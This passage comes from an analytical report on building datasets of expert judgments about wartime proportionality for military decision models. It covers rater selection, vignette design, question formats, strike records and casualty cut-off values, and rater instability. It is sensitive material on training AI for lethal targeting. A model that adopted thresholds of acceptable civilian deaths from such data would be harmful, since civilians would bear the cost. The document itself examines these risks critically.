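The committee contrasted a lawyer with a commander, but lawyers also disagree among themselves. Luban describes two "interpretive communities" of lawyers, each with shared assumptions about what the law means and how to read it. Military lawyers, who tend to speak of the "law of armed conflict", start from military necessity and treat legal limits as adjustments at the margins of war. Humanitarian lawyers, who tend to speak of "international humanitarian law", start from human dignity and make concessions to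 military necessity only reluctantly.

These starting points affect how each group reads the same treaty. When a treaty leaves a gap in the protection of civilians, military lawyers tend to assume that states left it on purpose, to keep their freedom of action. Humanitarian lawyers are more willing to fill the gap in line with the treaty's aim of protecting civilians. On proportionality, military lawyers want to give commanders broad discretion and object to courts or human rights organizations second-guessing them. Humanitarian lawyers defer to commanders much less, because they look at an attack from the position of the civilians who might be hit.

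Luban's example is the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. In 1995, Croatian artillery fired twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment block where the enemy leader Milan Martić lived. The trial judges accepted that disrupting Martić's ability to command offered a definite military advantage, but in 2011 they found the risk to civilians excessive. Military lawyers were outraged that judges had substituted their own weighing for a field commander's. The appeals chamber reversed Gotovina's conviction in 2012 and complained that the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of comparative military advantage and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties.

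On Luban's account, two lawyers can both give honest, competent answers and still disagree in case after case. A panel drawn from only one of the communities would hide this stable disagreement. Its raters might agree closely, and the collector could mistake their shared assumptions for the content of the law.

Luban calls the link between legal views and organizational cultures a conjecture and supports it with cases, speeches and conversations rather than measurements. He warns that his two labels are stereotypes, since some well-known experts have worked for both military and humanitarian organizations. He also thinks the communities could move closer together. He argues that a commander who calls an attack necessary is claiming that its extra military advantage over a safer option outweighs the extra harm to civilians, so civilian interests are already part of military necessity. Lawyers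 who accepted this would be asking the same question, but they could still disagree about how much advantage justifies one more death.

In the thresholds collected by Statman and colleagues, the officers' median for the enemy headquarters was lower than the scholars', which is also a reason not to guess a rater's answer from a job title. A collector who added scholars to a panel of officers to make it more protective could have made it less protective, although the scholars in this study were not a sample of human rights lawyers.

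### Whether outsiders can judge military advantage

Some military lawyers doubt that people without operational expertise should judge proportionality at all. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor who served in the US Army for 21 years and then became its senior law-of-war adviser, makes this case in *'Rules of War' are Complicated, not only in Gaza*, published by the American security think tank JINSA. He is replying to legal experts who accuse Israel of disproportionate attacks. Corn argues that nobody can call harm excessive without knowing what the attack was expected to gain. That depends on the mission, the enemy's situation and one's own, the available resources, the urgency, and the target's importance to the wider operation. Studying the law does not teach a person to assess these things, so Corn would give little weight to opinions that offer no credible basis for the claimed advantage.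 He makes an exception for lawyers who have helped plan attacks or taken part in military exercises.

Corn is right that a rater who doesn't understand the target cannot judge the attack. His argument is stronger for predicting military effects, where experience should help, than for weighing those effects against civilian harm. An officer may know that losing a headquarters would delay an enemy offensive by a week without knowing how many civilian lives that delay is worth. A collector could ask officers to estimate the delay, give that estimate to every rater, and see whether lawyers and officers still disagree. If they do, the lawyers' ignorance of military effects probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

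If a lack of relevant experience disqualifies lawyers from judging military advantage, it should also count against officers when they judge civilian harm. An officer who has planned many air strikes may know little about what happens to a family after it loses its house, or to a district after it loses its only clinic.

### Facts and politics among 331 lawyers

Even within one profession and one country, the choice of raters can matter a great deal. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 Israeli legal experts in June and July 2013 to judge a military plan for the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. Half were master's students who already had law degrees, and the others worked as legal experts in the public and private sectors.

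Each expert read one of 16 versions of the plan, assigned at random, which combined four goals with four sets of circumstances. The goal was to punish past attacks, to prevent a future attack, to prevent a more severe one, or to prevent a more severe one by killing more senior operatives. In the first set of circumstances, the targets were in a car in an urban part of Gaza. The second set added that capture was not feasible, the third also moved the car out of the urban area, and the fourth replaced it with a motorcycle, which was less likely to carry an uninvolved passenger.

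Relevant facts changed the answers. Experts were 20.0 percentage points more likely to judge the plan proportionate when its goal was preventive rather than punitive. Moving the car out of the urban area, which reduced the risk to bystanders, raised the probability by 23.7 points. Ruling out capture raised it by 13.6 points, although this result was only marginally significant. The other changes, including the severity of the attack to be prevented, had no clear effect. The severity result is surprising because severity is central to what the operation would gain. The wording may explain it, since the more severe version only mentioned that a similar attack two weeks earlier had killed more civilians.

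The experts also placed themselves on a five-point political scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely reflects hawkish or dovish views on the Arab-Israeli conflict. With the other variables held at their averages, the probability of judging the plan proportionate was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for those in the centre and 52.1 percent for doves. The difference between hawks and doves was larger than the effect of any single change to the plan.

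The researchers found no sign that the facts affected the two camps differently. Hawks and doves started from different positions, but both became more willing to approve the plan when its goal was preventive or when fewer bystanders were at risk. A developer who checked only whether the raters responded sensibly to the facts could miss the difference in their starting positions.

That difference matters most in close cases. Hawks' odds of approving the plan were about ten to one and doves' were about even, an odds ratio of roughly nine. If the same ratio held for a harder plan that 70 percent of hawks approved, only about 20 percent of doves would approve it. The majority answer would then depend on how many hawks and doves the collector had recruited.

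The political result is a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign facts but not political views. Those views may also reflect legally relevant judgments, although the researchers call them legally irrelevant. A dove, for example, might reject the plan because she expects the killing to provoke more attacks, which is a prediction about military advantage. The experiment also tested more than the proportionality rule, because its questions followed a 2006 judgment of Israel's Supreme Court that added requirements from domestic law, including that no less harmful means, such as capture, be available.

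The researchers expected that a more structured test would reduce the influence of politics. They compared experts' answers to the balancing question alone with the results of a full test, which a plan passed only if the expert also approved of its goal, considered it effective and thought less harmful means were unavailable. Fewer plans passed the full test, but the link with politics was, if anything, slightly stronger. A checklist may therefore make a panel stricter without making its answers less dependent on who is on it.

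The researchers warn against extending the results to real decisions, where they think the facts would probably matter more and political preferences less. The sample also came from one country, where the subject is politically divisive. A collector can still learn from the study that "lawyer" is too coarse a description of a rater. Asking officers or officials about their politics may be impractical, and storing the answers creates a privacy risk, but without any such information nobody can check whether the panel has a political bias.

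### The people under the bombs

None of the panels discussed so far set out to include people whom an attack might kill. Dill (2019), in *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data*, describes interviewing survivors of attacks in Afghanistan. She recruited 100 people in Kabul in 2015 and kept 87 in the study. They had been injured or had lost relatives, and all held the international coalition responsible.

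Interviewees who thought the coalition had harmed them unintentionally and unavoidably described the attack as relatively more legitimate than those who thought the harm was deliberate or avoidable. They were also more likely to place some or all of the blame on other parties to the war. But the interviewees' judgments did not follow the proportionality rule. Most had not thought about the military importance of the attack and were unsure of it, so they did not consider an attack more legitimate when it promised a greater military advantage.

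One reason to count such judgments is that the rule exists to protect civilians. Affected civilians know what the harm involves, including consequences that a count of deaths leaves out, and Dill's interviews show that their views depend on the circumstances of an attack. Their perspective can also change an expert's mind. A US officer writing in War on the Rocks had regarded civilian casualties as a sad but inevitable part of war, but he found this view inadequate after seeing the conflict from the perspective of Afghan civilians. His reasons were partly strategic, since even lawful harm could damage a mission that depended on local support.

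One objection to asking civilians is that the legal test depends on what a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have expected. Villagers do not have the attacker's information, and few of Dill's interviewees could say what the attack was for. People who have lost relatives also have a personal stake in the answer, but commanders have a stake in their own soldiers' lives, so this is not a reason to exclude only the bereaved. Lack of information is a more serious problem, though a collector could partly solve it by telling civilians what the experts are told about the target. Dill's interviews were about attacks people had lived through, so they cannot show how the same people would judge a vignette that stated the military advantage. Asking survivors to put a number on acceptable deaths could also cause them distress.

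A dataset meant to predict what reasonable commanders would decide should not combine civilians' answers with commanders' answers, because the two groups are answering different questions. It makes more sense to collect the civilians' answers separately and compare. If civilians consistently treat the loss of a well or a clinic as grave and officers barely react to it, the officers may be undervaluing that harm. An organiser who leaves civilians out should at least describe the result as the judgment of people on the attacking side.

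### The same opinions, a different majority

Suppose a collector shows officers and humanitarian lawyers the workshop vignette from earlier, in which a large bomb would destroy a store of rockets and kill eight civilians. In this invented example, 60 percent of the officers and 30 percent of the lawyers call the bomb acceptable. These rates are the same in both of the following panels of 100 people.

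| Panel | Officers who accept | Lawyers who accept | Total who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 officers, 20 lawyers | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| 50 officers, 50 lawyers | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The first panel labels the attack "not excessive" and the second labels it "excessive". Neither group has changed its view. If w is the share of officers on the panel, the share of all raters who accept the attack is

0.6w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.3w,

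which passes one half when w is two thirds. Whoever decides whether officers make up more or less than two thirds of the panel therefore decides the label.

An auditor can check for this problem by calculating each group's answer separately. The mix of experts on a panel can reverse the majority only if most of one group accepts an attack and most of the other rejects it. If 90 percent of officers and 70 percent of lawyers accept an attack, any mix of the two will have a majority in favor, but the size of that majority will depend on the mix. The size matters if a developer later treats 90 percent as a more confident answer than 70 percent.

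### What the organiser has to record

The organiser should record each rater's career, not only their current job. The label "legal adviser" alone would not identify Luban's experts who have worked on both sides or Corn's lawyers with operational experience. It also helps to know whether two raters have served together, since one may rely on the other's view of a target's value.

The experts' nationality needs the same care. Some of the Quebec experts had received radically different answers from different armed forces to the same hypothetical scenario. One pointed to armies that had absorbed former rebels after a civil war, whose officers had not gone through the usual training. The Quebec meeting included experts from 16 countries, among them Colombia, Thailand and Nigeria, while the experiment by Statman and colleagues covered only two armies. An army building a model for its own use may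 have good reason to ask only its own officers, but it should not present their answers as a universal legal standard. Experts at Quebec argued that the standard cannot vary with military culture, because an army that had always taken great care would then face a stricter legal limit than one that had habitually disregarded civilian harm.

Organisers should fix the quota for each group before anyone sees the answers. In the workshop example, an organiser who already knew how each group had voted could choose the verdict by recruiting a few more officers. Organisers should also record how many people in each group refused, dropped out or gave no usable answer, because a panel planned as half officers and half lawyers can end up with a very different mix.

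Weighting the answers after recruitment raises the same issue. Counting every person equally gives the 80 officers in the first panel four times as much influence as the 20 lawyers. Counting the two groups equally reduces acceptance from 54 to 45 percent and reverses the majority, just as recruiting 50 of each did. Models that keep the groups separate can postpone this choice, but someone still has to make it if the final system must give one answer. Neither weighting is neutral, so the organiser has to justify the one used.

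Finally, the record should show whether raters could confer. Real commanders usually hear from their staff before deciding, so having raters work alone is in some ways unrealistic. The Quebec experts also found that working through scenarios and comparing views helps officers develop common yardsticks. But discussion can produce agreement in several ways. The rater in the workshop example who misread "eight" as "eighteen" would probably correct the mistake, which improves the data. The two who gave more weight to eight lives might be persuaded by a good argument, or might defer to a colonel. If the organiser collects private answers before and after the discussion, an auditor can see who changed their answer and in which direction, and ask them why.

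## Writing the cases and the questions

Choosing experts carefully helps little if they imagine different cases. A vignette a few sentences long leaves out most of what a commander would know, and raters fill the gaps from their own experience. In the earlier formula T = c × V, the data collector wants to learn the rater's coefficient c but observes only the threshold T. Raters who make different assumptions about the target's value V will appear to disagree about the tradeoff even if they share the same c.

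### What raters fill in for themselves

The value of a target depends on the operation around it. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to convince the Germans that the invasion would come there. Gisel notes that diversions like this bring little advantage in isolation but may bring a great deal as part of the whole. Ten states, including the UK, Germany and Australia, declared on ratifying Additional Protocol I that they measure military advantage over the attack as a whole. Lawyers still disagree about how large that whole may be, with some extending it to the entire campaign and others insisting on a finite operation. A rater who takes the wider view may see more value in a minor bridge, and so accept more deaths, than one who considers only the bridge.

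Lawyers also disagree about which gains count as military. The ICRC's 1987 commentary counts only gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces, and disregards advantages that would appear only in the long term. A later manual on air and missile warfare accepts anything that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's. Gisel also asks how to account for the military disadvantages of an attack. In a counter-insurgency, killing civilians can make the population less willing to share intelligence. An officer who has fought in one may subtract this disadvantage from the expected gain without mentioning it, while an officer trained for tank battles may not think of it.

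Then there is the chance that the attack fails. Prosecutors in the Gotovina case argued that the advantage is the target's value relative to the likelihood of actually destroying or neutralizing it. If G is the gain from a successful attack and p is the probability of success, then V = p × G, and

T = c × p × G.

The formula fails when p is very small, because an advantage that will probably never materialize is hardly "anticipated". Otherwise, it shows how differences in unstated assumptions multiply. If two raters have the same coefficient, but one assumes twice the chance of success, twice the daily effect on the enemy, and an effect that lasts twice as long, their thresholds will differ eightfold. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the scholars' upper and lower quartiles for the headquarters differed tenfold, so missing facts could in principle explain most of that gap. They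 probably explain less, because a rater who is optimistic about one of these facts may be pessimistic about another.

The expected harm can be just as unclear. "Eight expected deaths" could describe a house where eight people sleep every night, or a hall that is empty nine nights in ten and holds eighty people on the tenth. The average is eight in both cases, but the most likely toll in the hall is zero. Raters will judge the hall differently depending on whether they go by the average, the most likely result or the worst one. Thresholds are ambiguous in the same way, since a rater who writes "50" may mean an average of 50 or a maximum of 50.

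Raters also differ in how far they trace an attack's consequences. The Quebec experts spent one session on the later effects of an attack and another on types of harm whose relevance is disputed, including illness, mental harm, economic loss and displacement. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the proportionality rule covers foreseeable damage to the sewers beneath a target. A rater who expects broken sewers to spread disease may reject an attack that another rater accepts after counting only the people in the building.

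### Three levels of war

Military doctrine divides war into three levels. At the strategic level, leaders decide whether to fight and for what purpose. At the operational level, commanders turn those aims into plans for a particular area and period. The fighting takes place at the tactical level. Bohrer and Mark Osiel argue that proportionality means something different at each level, and that other writers are wrong to look for a single standard for the whole chain of command.

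They give an example for each level. At the strategic level, a state that keeps losing soldiers in border attacks considers a large campaign to deter the enemy, although the campaign will probably harm more civilians than the attacks have harmed soldiers. At the operational level, a division commander has to capture a town and can either bomb the enemy positions or send troops from house to house. At the tactical level, a company knows the enemy is holding one of the company's soldiers in a house with an elderly couple, who will probably die in the crossfire if the company attempts a rescue.

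The strategic example falls under a separate body of law, which governs the decision to use force. That law lets leaders consider much broader aims than the "concrete and direct" advantage of a single attack. A rater who rejects an air strike because they think the war isn't worth fighting has therefore answered a different question from the one the collector asked.

The same rule applies at the other two levels, but the people applying it know different things. Like the Quebec experts, Bohrer and Osiel think that people close to the fighting have less information and are more prone to bias, and they conclude that low-ranking soldiers generally cannot assess an attack as a whole. Force that looks indefensible from one street may be justified by the division's plan, and the reverse can also happen. On this reading, the law expects such soldiers to spare civilians as far as they can and to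 disobey an obviously excessive order, but not to reassess the whole attack. Gisel records some opposition to being lenient with junior ranks. A very large majority of the delegations that negotiated the Protocol wanted the duty of precaution to cover close combat, where junior officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians.

A collector need not settle that dispute, but a vignette should state who is deciding, what that person knows and how long they have. Otherwise a sergeant and a general will each imagine the decision from their own position, and an analyst may mistake the difference for a disagreement about how much weight to give civilian lives.

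### Whether a soldier's safety is a military advantage

The division commander's choice also involves a dispute that extra facts cannot settle. Bombing the town protects the troops and endangers the residents, while fighting from house to house does the opposite. Lawyers call the effort to keep one's own troops safe "force protection". Bohrer and Osiel compare three positions on how much it may cost civilians:

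- Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, rank the lives of a state's soldiers above those of foreign civilians.
- The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer put foreign civilians first, unless the risk to the soldiers would guarantee that the mission fails.
- Luban values soldiers and civilians equally, and would let soldiers transfer risk to civilians only at a ratio of one to one.

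Governments and lawyers also disagree on whether the safety of the attacking force counts as a military advantage. Australia declared when it ratified the Protocol that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces", and the US law of war manual lists improving that security as a possible goal of an attack. In an example from *The Principle of Proportionality* (2012), an article on force protection, destroying an enemy tank that is attacking one's troops brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank as it drives through a village, because it also protects the troops. On this view, the attacker may accept more civilian deaths when the tank is attacking. The report of a 2005 expert meeting in Geneva records the opposite position, that forces must never protect themselves at the expense of the civilian population.

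Luban objects that a soldier's life would count twice if a commander considered both the soldier's worth as a person and usefulness to the mission. Bohrer and Osiel reply that these are separate values, and that only usefulness changes with the circumstances. A platoon the army needs for a second operation is a greater asset than one with nothing left to do. They also imagine a state that can save its chief of staff from assassination only by attacking first. They doubt anyone would forbid the attack merely because it would kill more than one foreign civilian.

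That example shows that some soldiers have great military value, but it doesn't show how far a commander may count that value. Without a limit, a commander could justify bombing almost anything. Bohrer and Osiel recognize this danger and hold that soldiers must always accept some nontrivial risk to spare civilians. How much more they must accept depends on the mission. Bohrer and Osiel give no figure for the minimum, so two raters can both accept their account and still disagree about the town.

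The choice also depends on how long the attack takes. If the enemy is firing mortars from the town at the attacker's own civilians, a slow ground assault leaves those civilians under fire for longer. If a vignette includes only the soldiers and the residents, raters have to guess whether anyone else is in danger.

### The workshop case with the gaps filled

The workshop vignette from earlier is thin in most of these ways. A fuller version might read:

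> You command a division and have one hour to decide on an air strike. An armed group keeps 40 rockets, its last in the district, in a workshop at the edge of a town, and will move them tomorrow. In three days your division will cross a river within their range. If the rockets survive, your staff expect the group to fire them at the crossing, kill about six of your soldiers and delay the division by two days. A large bomb has a nine in ten chance of destroying all the rockets. If it fails, it will destroy none of them, but the civilian harm will be the same. Eight people sleep in the adjoining houses every night, and your staff expect the strike to kill all of them. The blast will also cut off water to 2,000 people for a week, but tankers can supply them, and your staff expect no illness or further deaths. No ground force can arrive in time, and no smaller weapon would destroy more than half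 the rockets. The aircraft can strike from beyond the reach of air defences.

The dissenter who assumed that the group could not fire its rockets soon no longer has that reason to object. Raters now all have the same information about the chance of success, the length of the delay, the later harm and the decision-maker's position. But the two dissenters who simply gave more weight to eight lives will probably still object. Some raters will count the six soldiers as part of the military advantage and others will not. The new version also won't help the rater who misread "eight" as "eighteen", because it is longer and there is more to misread.

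A collector can study the dispute over soldiers' safety by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a ground raid is possible. It would be as likely as the bomb to destroy the rockets, but three soldiers would die. The raid would also kill two civilians in one version and six in another. In both versions, the bomb would kill eight civilians and no soldiers.

| | Raid kills 2 civilians | Raid kills 6 civilians |
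|---|---|---|
| Extra civilian deaths if the commander bombs | 6 | 2 |
| Extra civilian deaths per soldier saved | 2 | 0.67 |
| Kasher and Yadlin | bomb | bomb |
| Luban | raid | bomb |
| Margalit and Walzer | raid | raid |

A rater's two answers together can therefore show which of the three positions the rater holds, but one answer alone cannot. Real raters may use some other ratio, and adding more versions of the case would narrow down which one.

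The collector can also measure how much of the spread comes from missing facts. Half the panel, chosen at random, gets the thin vignette, the other half gets the full one with the eight deaths removed, and both are asked for a threshold. If the ratio of the upper to the lower quartile were 10 for the thin vignette and 4 for the full one, the spread on the logarithmic scale would be about 40 percent smaller for the full one, since log 4 is 0.6 times log 10. Some of that reduction might come from anchoring, because the full version contains more numbers.

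When a case supplies the expected harm and the chance of success, raters no longer estimate them, so their answers reflect only how they weigh them. Anyone who uses a model trained on those answers has to supply the same facts, and in a real operation the staff may have nothing as definite as "nine in ten".

### Five ways to answer

Even when a vignette is complete, the form of the question affects what the collector can learn from it. In the original example, raters choose between a large bomb that destroys all the rockets and kills eight civilians, and a small one that destroys half the rockets and kills two. Three invented raters would accept at most 1, 10 and 200 deaths for destroying all the rockets, and half as many for destroying half of them. Each of these invented raters subtracts the deaths they expect from the deaths they would accept, and prefers the bomb with the higher result.

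| Question | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable number of deaths for all the rockets | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Is the large bomb lawful? | unlawful | lawful | lawful |
| Large bomb or small bomb? | small | small | large |
| From 1 (clearly not excessive) to 7 (clearly excessive), how excessive is the large bomb? | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The legal question groups B with C, and the pairwise choice groups B with A. The algebra explains why. For a rater with threshold T, the margin is T − 8 for the large bomb and T/2 − 2 for the small one. The large bomb has the larger margin only if

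T − 8 > T/2 − 2, which means T > 12.

The legal question therefore separates thresholds below 8 from the rest, and the pairwise choice separates those above 12, but neither indicates that C would accept twenty times as many deaths as B.

The pairwise choice also hides that A considers both bombs unlawful and picks the small one as the lesser wrong, while B would allow either, because the training file will contain the same entry for both raters. Offering "neither" as a third option would reveal A's view, but the collector would then lose A's ranking of the two bombs. Asking whether each attack is lawful and then which one the rater prefers keeps both pieces of information. Still, pairwise choices don't require raters to invent a number, and the answers suit the standard way of training a reward model.

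A maximum number gives the most information about the tradeoff, and under the assumption above the collector could work out A's, B's and C's other answers from it. But a rater may answer "50" without much conviction. It might help to ask for two numbers, the largest toll the rater would confidently accept and the smallest they would confidently call excessive. A rater who answers 20 and 150 is unsure over a much wider range than one who answers 45 and 55. A number of deaths also leaves out injuries and damage to property, which the law also counts.

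Asking raters whether an attack is lawful or unlawful comes closest to the question a legal adviser answers in practice. However, raters can call an attack unlawful without weighing harm against advantage, for instance because a smaller bomb was available, so they need to state their reason. Asking separately whether they would order the attack would distinguish their view of the law from their personal willingness.

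A graded scale records how strongly a rater objects, but one rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 3, and some raters avoid the ends of the scale. Verbal labels help, especially if they separate "excessive" from the criminal test of "clearly excessive". The collector could also give everyone a few obvious cases, such as the farmer beside the ammunition dump, to see how each rater uses the scale.

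Some raters will want to answer "cannot say". If the form doesn't allow this, they will guess or leave the question blank, and the collector won't learn why. A rater may need another fact, find the case too close to call, lack the relevant expertise, or reject the idea of putting a number on lives. The collector can supply a missing fact and ask again, but a rater who finds the case too close to call has already given a useful answer. An analyst who deletes "cannot say" answers will make the panel look more certain than it was.

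### Records of past strikes

Raters who judge vignettes know that nobody will die as a result. Records of past strikes seem to avoid most of the problems of invented cases, because they come from people who had to decide with real information and real consequences. A military developer may have thousands of these records.

A commander's recorded decision may reflect orders rather than the commander's own judgment. Senior officers issue orders and rules of engagement, the instructions that tell troops when they may use force. Bohrer and Osiel write that these generally allow higher ranks, but not lower ranks, to depart from particular restrictions when circumstances reasonably require it. A captain may therefore think an attack proportionate but not carry it out because he or she lacks the authority. Several of the Quebec experts thought that such policies may protect civilians more effectively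 than international law alone. States may make their policies stricter than the law, though not weaker, and can change them without a change in the law.

The stated reason for a strike can also mislead. According to Margulies, some American units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence against an imminent threat, which let them bypass rules of engagement and planning procedures meant to limit civilian harm. A model trained on records of these strikes could learn that the word "imminent" justifies more deaths. Margulies also notes that large organizations often ignore how widely their members' decisions vary on similar facts, so a developer who uses records still faces the problem of disagreement.

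The figures in the records may be wrong as well. Defense Daily, a trade publication, quotes the view that the American method of estimating collateral damage could be recalibrated if it turned out to systematically underestimate civilian casualties. Suppose commanders approved attacks with estimates of up to 10 deaths, but the attacks killed, on average, twice as many people as estimated. A model trained on the estimates would learn a limit of 10. If the force later adopted accurate estimates, the model would reject an attack expected to kill 15 people, although commanders had routinely approved attacks that deadly when the estimate was 7 or 8. The model's advice would become stricter even though no one had changed their view of the tradeoff.

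### The non-combatant casualty cut-off value

The clearest example of policy in strike records is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the casualty figure in standing orders above which a commander needs approval from higher up.

The US military used numerical values of this kind in its campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. According to Defense Daily, the targeting process was supposed to take into account the target's value, how densely built up the area was, and nearby structures such as homes, mosques and bridges. The ceiling also changed with the campaign. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links the greater tolerance for civilian deaths to a revised strategy focused on recapturing Ramadi, raiding the group's leaders more often and increasing pressure on Raqqa. The Pentagon removed the NCV from its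 doctrine in 2018, and officials and advocates later discussed whether to bring it back or use a non-numerical measure.

The term "non-combatant value" (NCV) can cause mistakes in a dataset because sources use it differently. Military Times uses it for a property of the target, where a value of zero means aircraft can hit the target with no chance of killing civilians. The Soufan Center, a security research organization, uses it for the number of civilians the military considers acceptable to put at risk, and reports continuing confusion about what that number is. A column labelled "NCV" could contain either an estimate for one target or a limit set by headquarters.

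To see what a model would learn from such records, imagine a commander who, in both March and April, would accept up to 15 deaths to destroy a certain type of rocket store. His NCV is zero in March, and headquarters raises it to ten in April. He receives one proposal each month, both with eight expected deaths. He has to refer the March proposal to his superiors, who reject it, and he approves the April one himself.

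If the developer leaves out the ceiling, the two records show opposite decisions in cases that look identical, and an analyst could mistake a change of policy for label noise. If the developer includes it, the model can predict both decisions correctly, but only by learning what headquarters allowed. Those predictions could help an officer who wants to know whether a request will succeed, but they would not provide an independent judgment on whether eight deaths are excessive.

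The records contain some information about the commander's threshold. If he freely approved eight deaths, his threshold was at least eight. The March referral doesn't set an upper limit, because he had to make it. Even the lower limit assumes that he weighed the case. Dorsey warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that a fixed figure can turn the assessment into a calculation that commanders rubber-stamp. She quotes an operator interviewed by *+972 Magazine*, who said that Israeli forces in Gaza could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike killed up to 20 civilians. If that account is accurate, records from such a policy would show the same limit for very different targets, and a model trained on them would learn to ignore military advantage.

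None of this makes the NCV unlawful in itself. Graham (2018) argues in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that critics who call the NCV a war crime overlook the Rome Statute's requirements for the attacker's state of mind. But a lawful ceiling can still be a poor source of training data. Dorsey notes that AI tools for military decisions already draw to varying degrees on data from past strikes, and she cites the ICRC's warning that training algorithms on overly permissive rules will get civilians killed faster and on a larger scale. A model trained on overly strict records would instead treat a temporary policy of restraint as the limit of the law.

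### Secret files and attacks that never happened

Outside researchers can rarely check any of this, because armed forces do not usually publish what a commander knew at the time of an attack. The American instruction on estimating collateral damage is also classified. An auditor without clearance could see that a strike killed eight people but not how many deaths the staff had predicted, what they expected to gain or which ceiling applied.

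Public casualty figures fill only part of the gap. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense (DoD), limits its report on civilian casualties in 2025 to cases where it judged that at least one civilian casualty was more likely than not. A strike judged 40 percent likely to have killed a civilian therefore adds nothing to the total. The report also covers only weapons operated by US forces, so a researcher studying a coalition would need other countries' figures too. Internal records can also need correction. In a partly redacted report, the DoD Inspector General (2021) recommended reviewing civilian casualty allegations back to January 2019 and conducting new assessments where the review found discrepancies.

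Decisions not to attack are the hardest to recover. If an analyst drops a target from the list because it is beside a school, the commander may never receive a proposal, and a file of completed strikes will not include the decision. Suppose staff consider 100 possible attacks, discard 40 because of the likely civilian harm and send 60 to the commander, who approves 57. His approval rate is 95 percent, but only 57 percent of the attacks first considered were approved. A model trained on the 60 proposals would have little evidence of how much likely civilian harm led staff to discard an attack, and one trained only on completed strikes would have no examples of refusals.

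A force could combine the two methods by giving old proposals from its archives, including rejected ones where the files survive, to raters who had no part in the decisions. Each file would contain what the commander knew at the time, but not the NCV, the decision or the outcome, since knowing how an attack ended can bias a judgment of it. The raters would judge real cases with realistic gaps in the information, and the collector could compare their answers with what the institution allowed. Discarded ideas that nobody wrote down would still be missing, so the staff would have to start recording such ideas.

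## Telling careless or unstable answers from real disagreement

Even well-chosen raters who read a complete vignette will give different answers. In his reply to Statman and colleagues, Mordechai Kremnitzer traces part of the disagreement among their experts to three causes: the proportionality rule is vague, people estimate the military advantage differently, and they have opposed moral intuitions about attacks that kill civilians. These intuitions range from objecting to any such killing to accepting any number of deaths if the military advantage justifies it. Answers in any real collection of judgments will also differ because of slips, such as misreading a number, and instability, when a rater reads the same case correctly twice but answers differently.

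More data can mean more raters, repeated answers from the same raters, or more facts in the vignette. These help with different causes.

| Cause | Same rater, same case, a month later | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | usually the same answer | an agreed reading of the rule |
| Opposed moral intuitions | usually the same answer | nothing in the collector's power; more answers only measure it |
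| Different estimates of the advantage | the same answer, if the rater makes the same assumptions | more facts in the vignette |
| Slips | usually a different answer | asking again |
| Instability | sometimes a different answer | averaging repeated answers |

Recruiting more raters makes the average more precise, but it doesn't clarify the rule or bring raters' moral intuitions closer together. Kremnitzer therefore proposes reducing differences in estimates by having decision-makers describe the military advantage as clearly as possible and, where they can, translate it into lives saved on both sides. To reduce vagueness, he would adopt a binding reading under which an attack is lawful only if its realistic advantage significantly outweighs the harm to civilians. That reading is stricter than the Protocol's, so raters instructed to use it might agree more closely, but they would be applying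 a different rule.

### Two populations that split in half

In an invented population A, half the raters have a harm threshold of 10 deaths and half have a threshold of 200. In population B, everyone's threshold is about 45, but it varies at random from one occasion to the next. A collector asks both populations about an attack that would kill 45 civilians. In A, the raters with a threshold of 200 accept it and the others reject it. In B, each rater is as likely to accept it as reject it. Both populations split 50:50, and a majority vote would hide the difference however many raters took part.

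A month later, the collector asks everyone again. All the raters in A repeat their answers. If the answers in B are independent, a quarter of its raters accept both times, a quarter reject both times, and half change their answer. Ten raters from B would all repeat their answers only about once in a thousand attempts, so the collector can tell these two populations apart even with a small panel.

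Real panels will fall in between. Suppose a share f of the raters decide this case by tossing a coin and the rest always give the same answer. Half of the coin-tossers will give the same answer twice by chance, so the share who change their answer is f/2. If 15 percent of a panel change their answers, about 30 percent were tossing a coin.

Changing the number of deaths also separates A from B. At 20 deaths, A still splits evenly, while nearly everyone in B accepts the attack, provided their thresholds rarely fall that low. But changing the number doesn't separate B from a population C, in which each rater has a fixed threshold and the thresholds are spread around 45 exactly as B's are. If each rater judges one attack once, B and C produce the same pattern of answers at every number of deaths. The collector has to ask the same raters the same question again to find out whether they waver,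 as in B, or disagree with each other, as in C.

Raters who are asked about the same case twice may recognise it and repeat their earlier answer from memory, which makes an unstable answer look stable. The collector can reduce this risk by changing the place names and the order of the facts, and by waiting longer before asking again. But over a long gap people may change their minds, for instance after a deployment. When a rater's two answers differ, it helps to show the rater both and ask which one they stand by. The first answer is label noise if the rater says they misread the case, but not if they explain that their view has changed.

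### Choosing who gets a kidney, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers to moral questions. The researchers asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and how many elderly people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and the features in a different order. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

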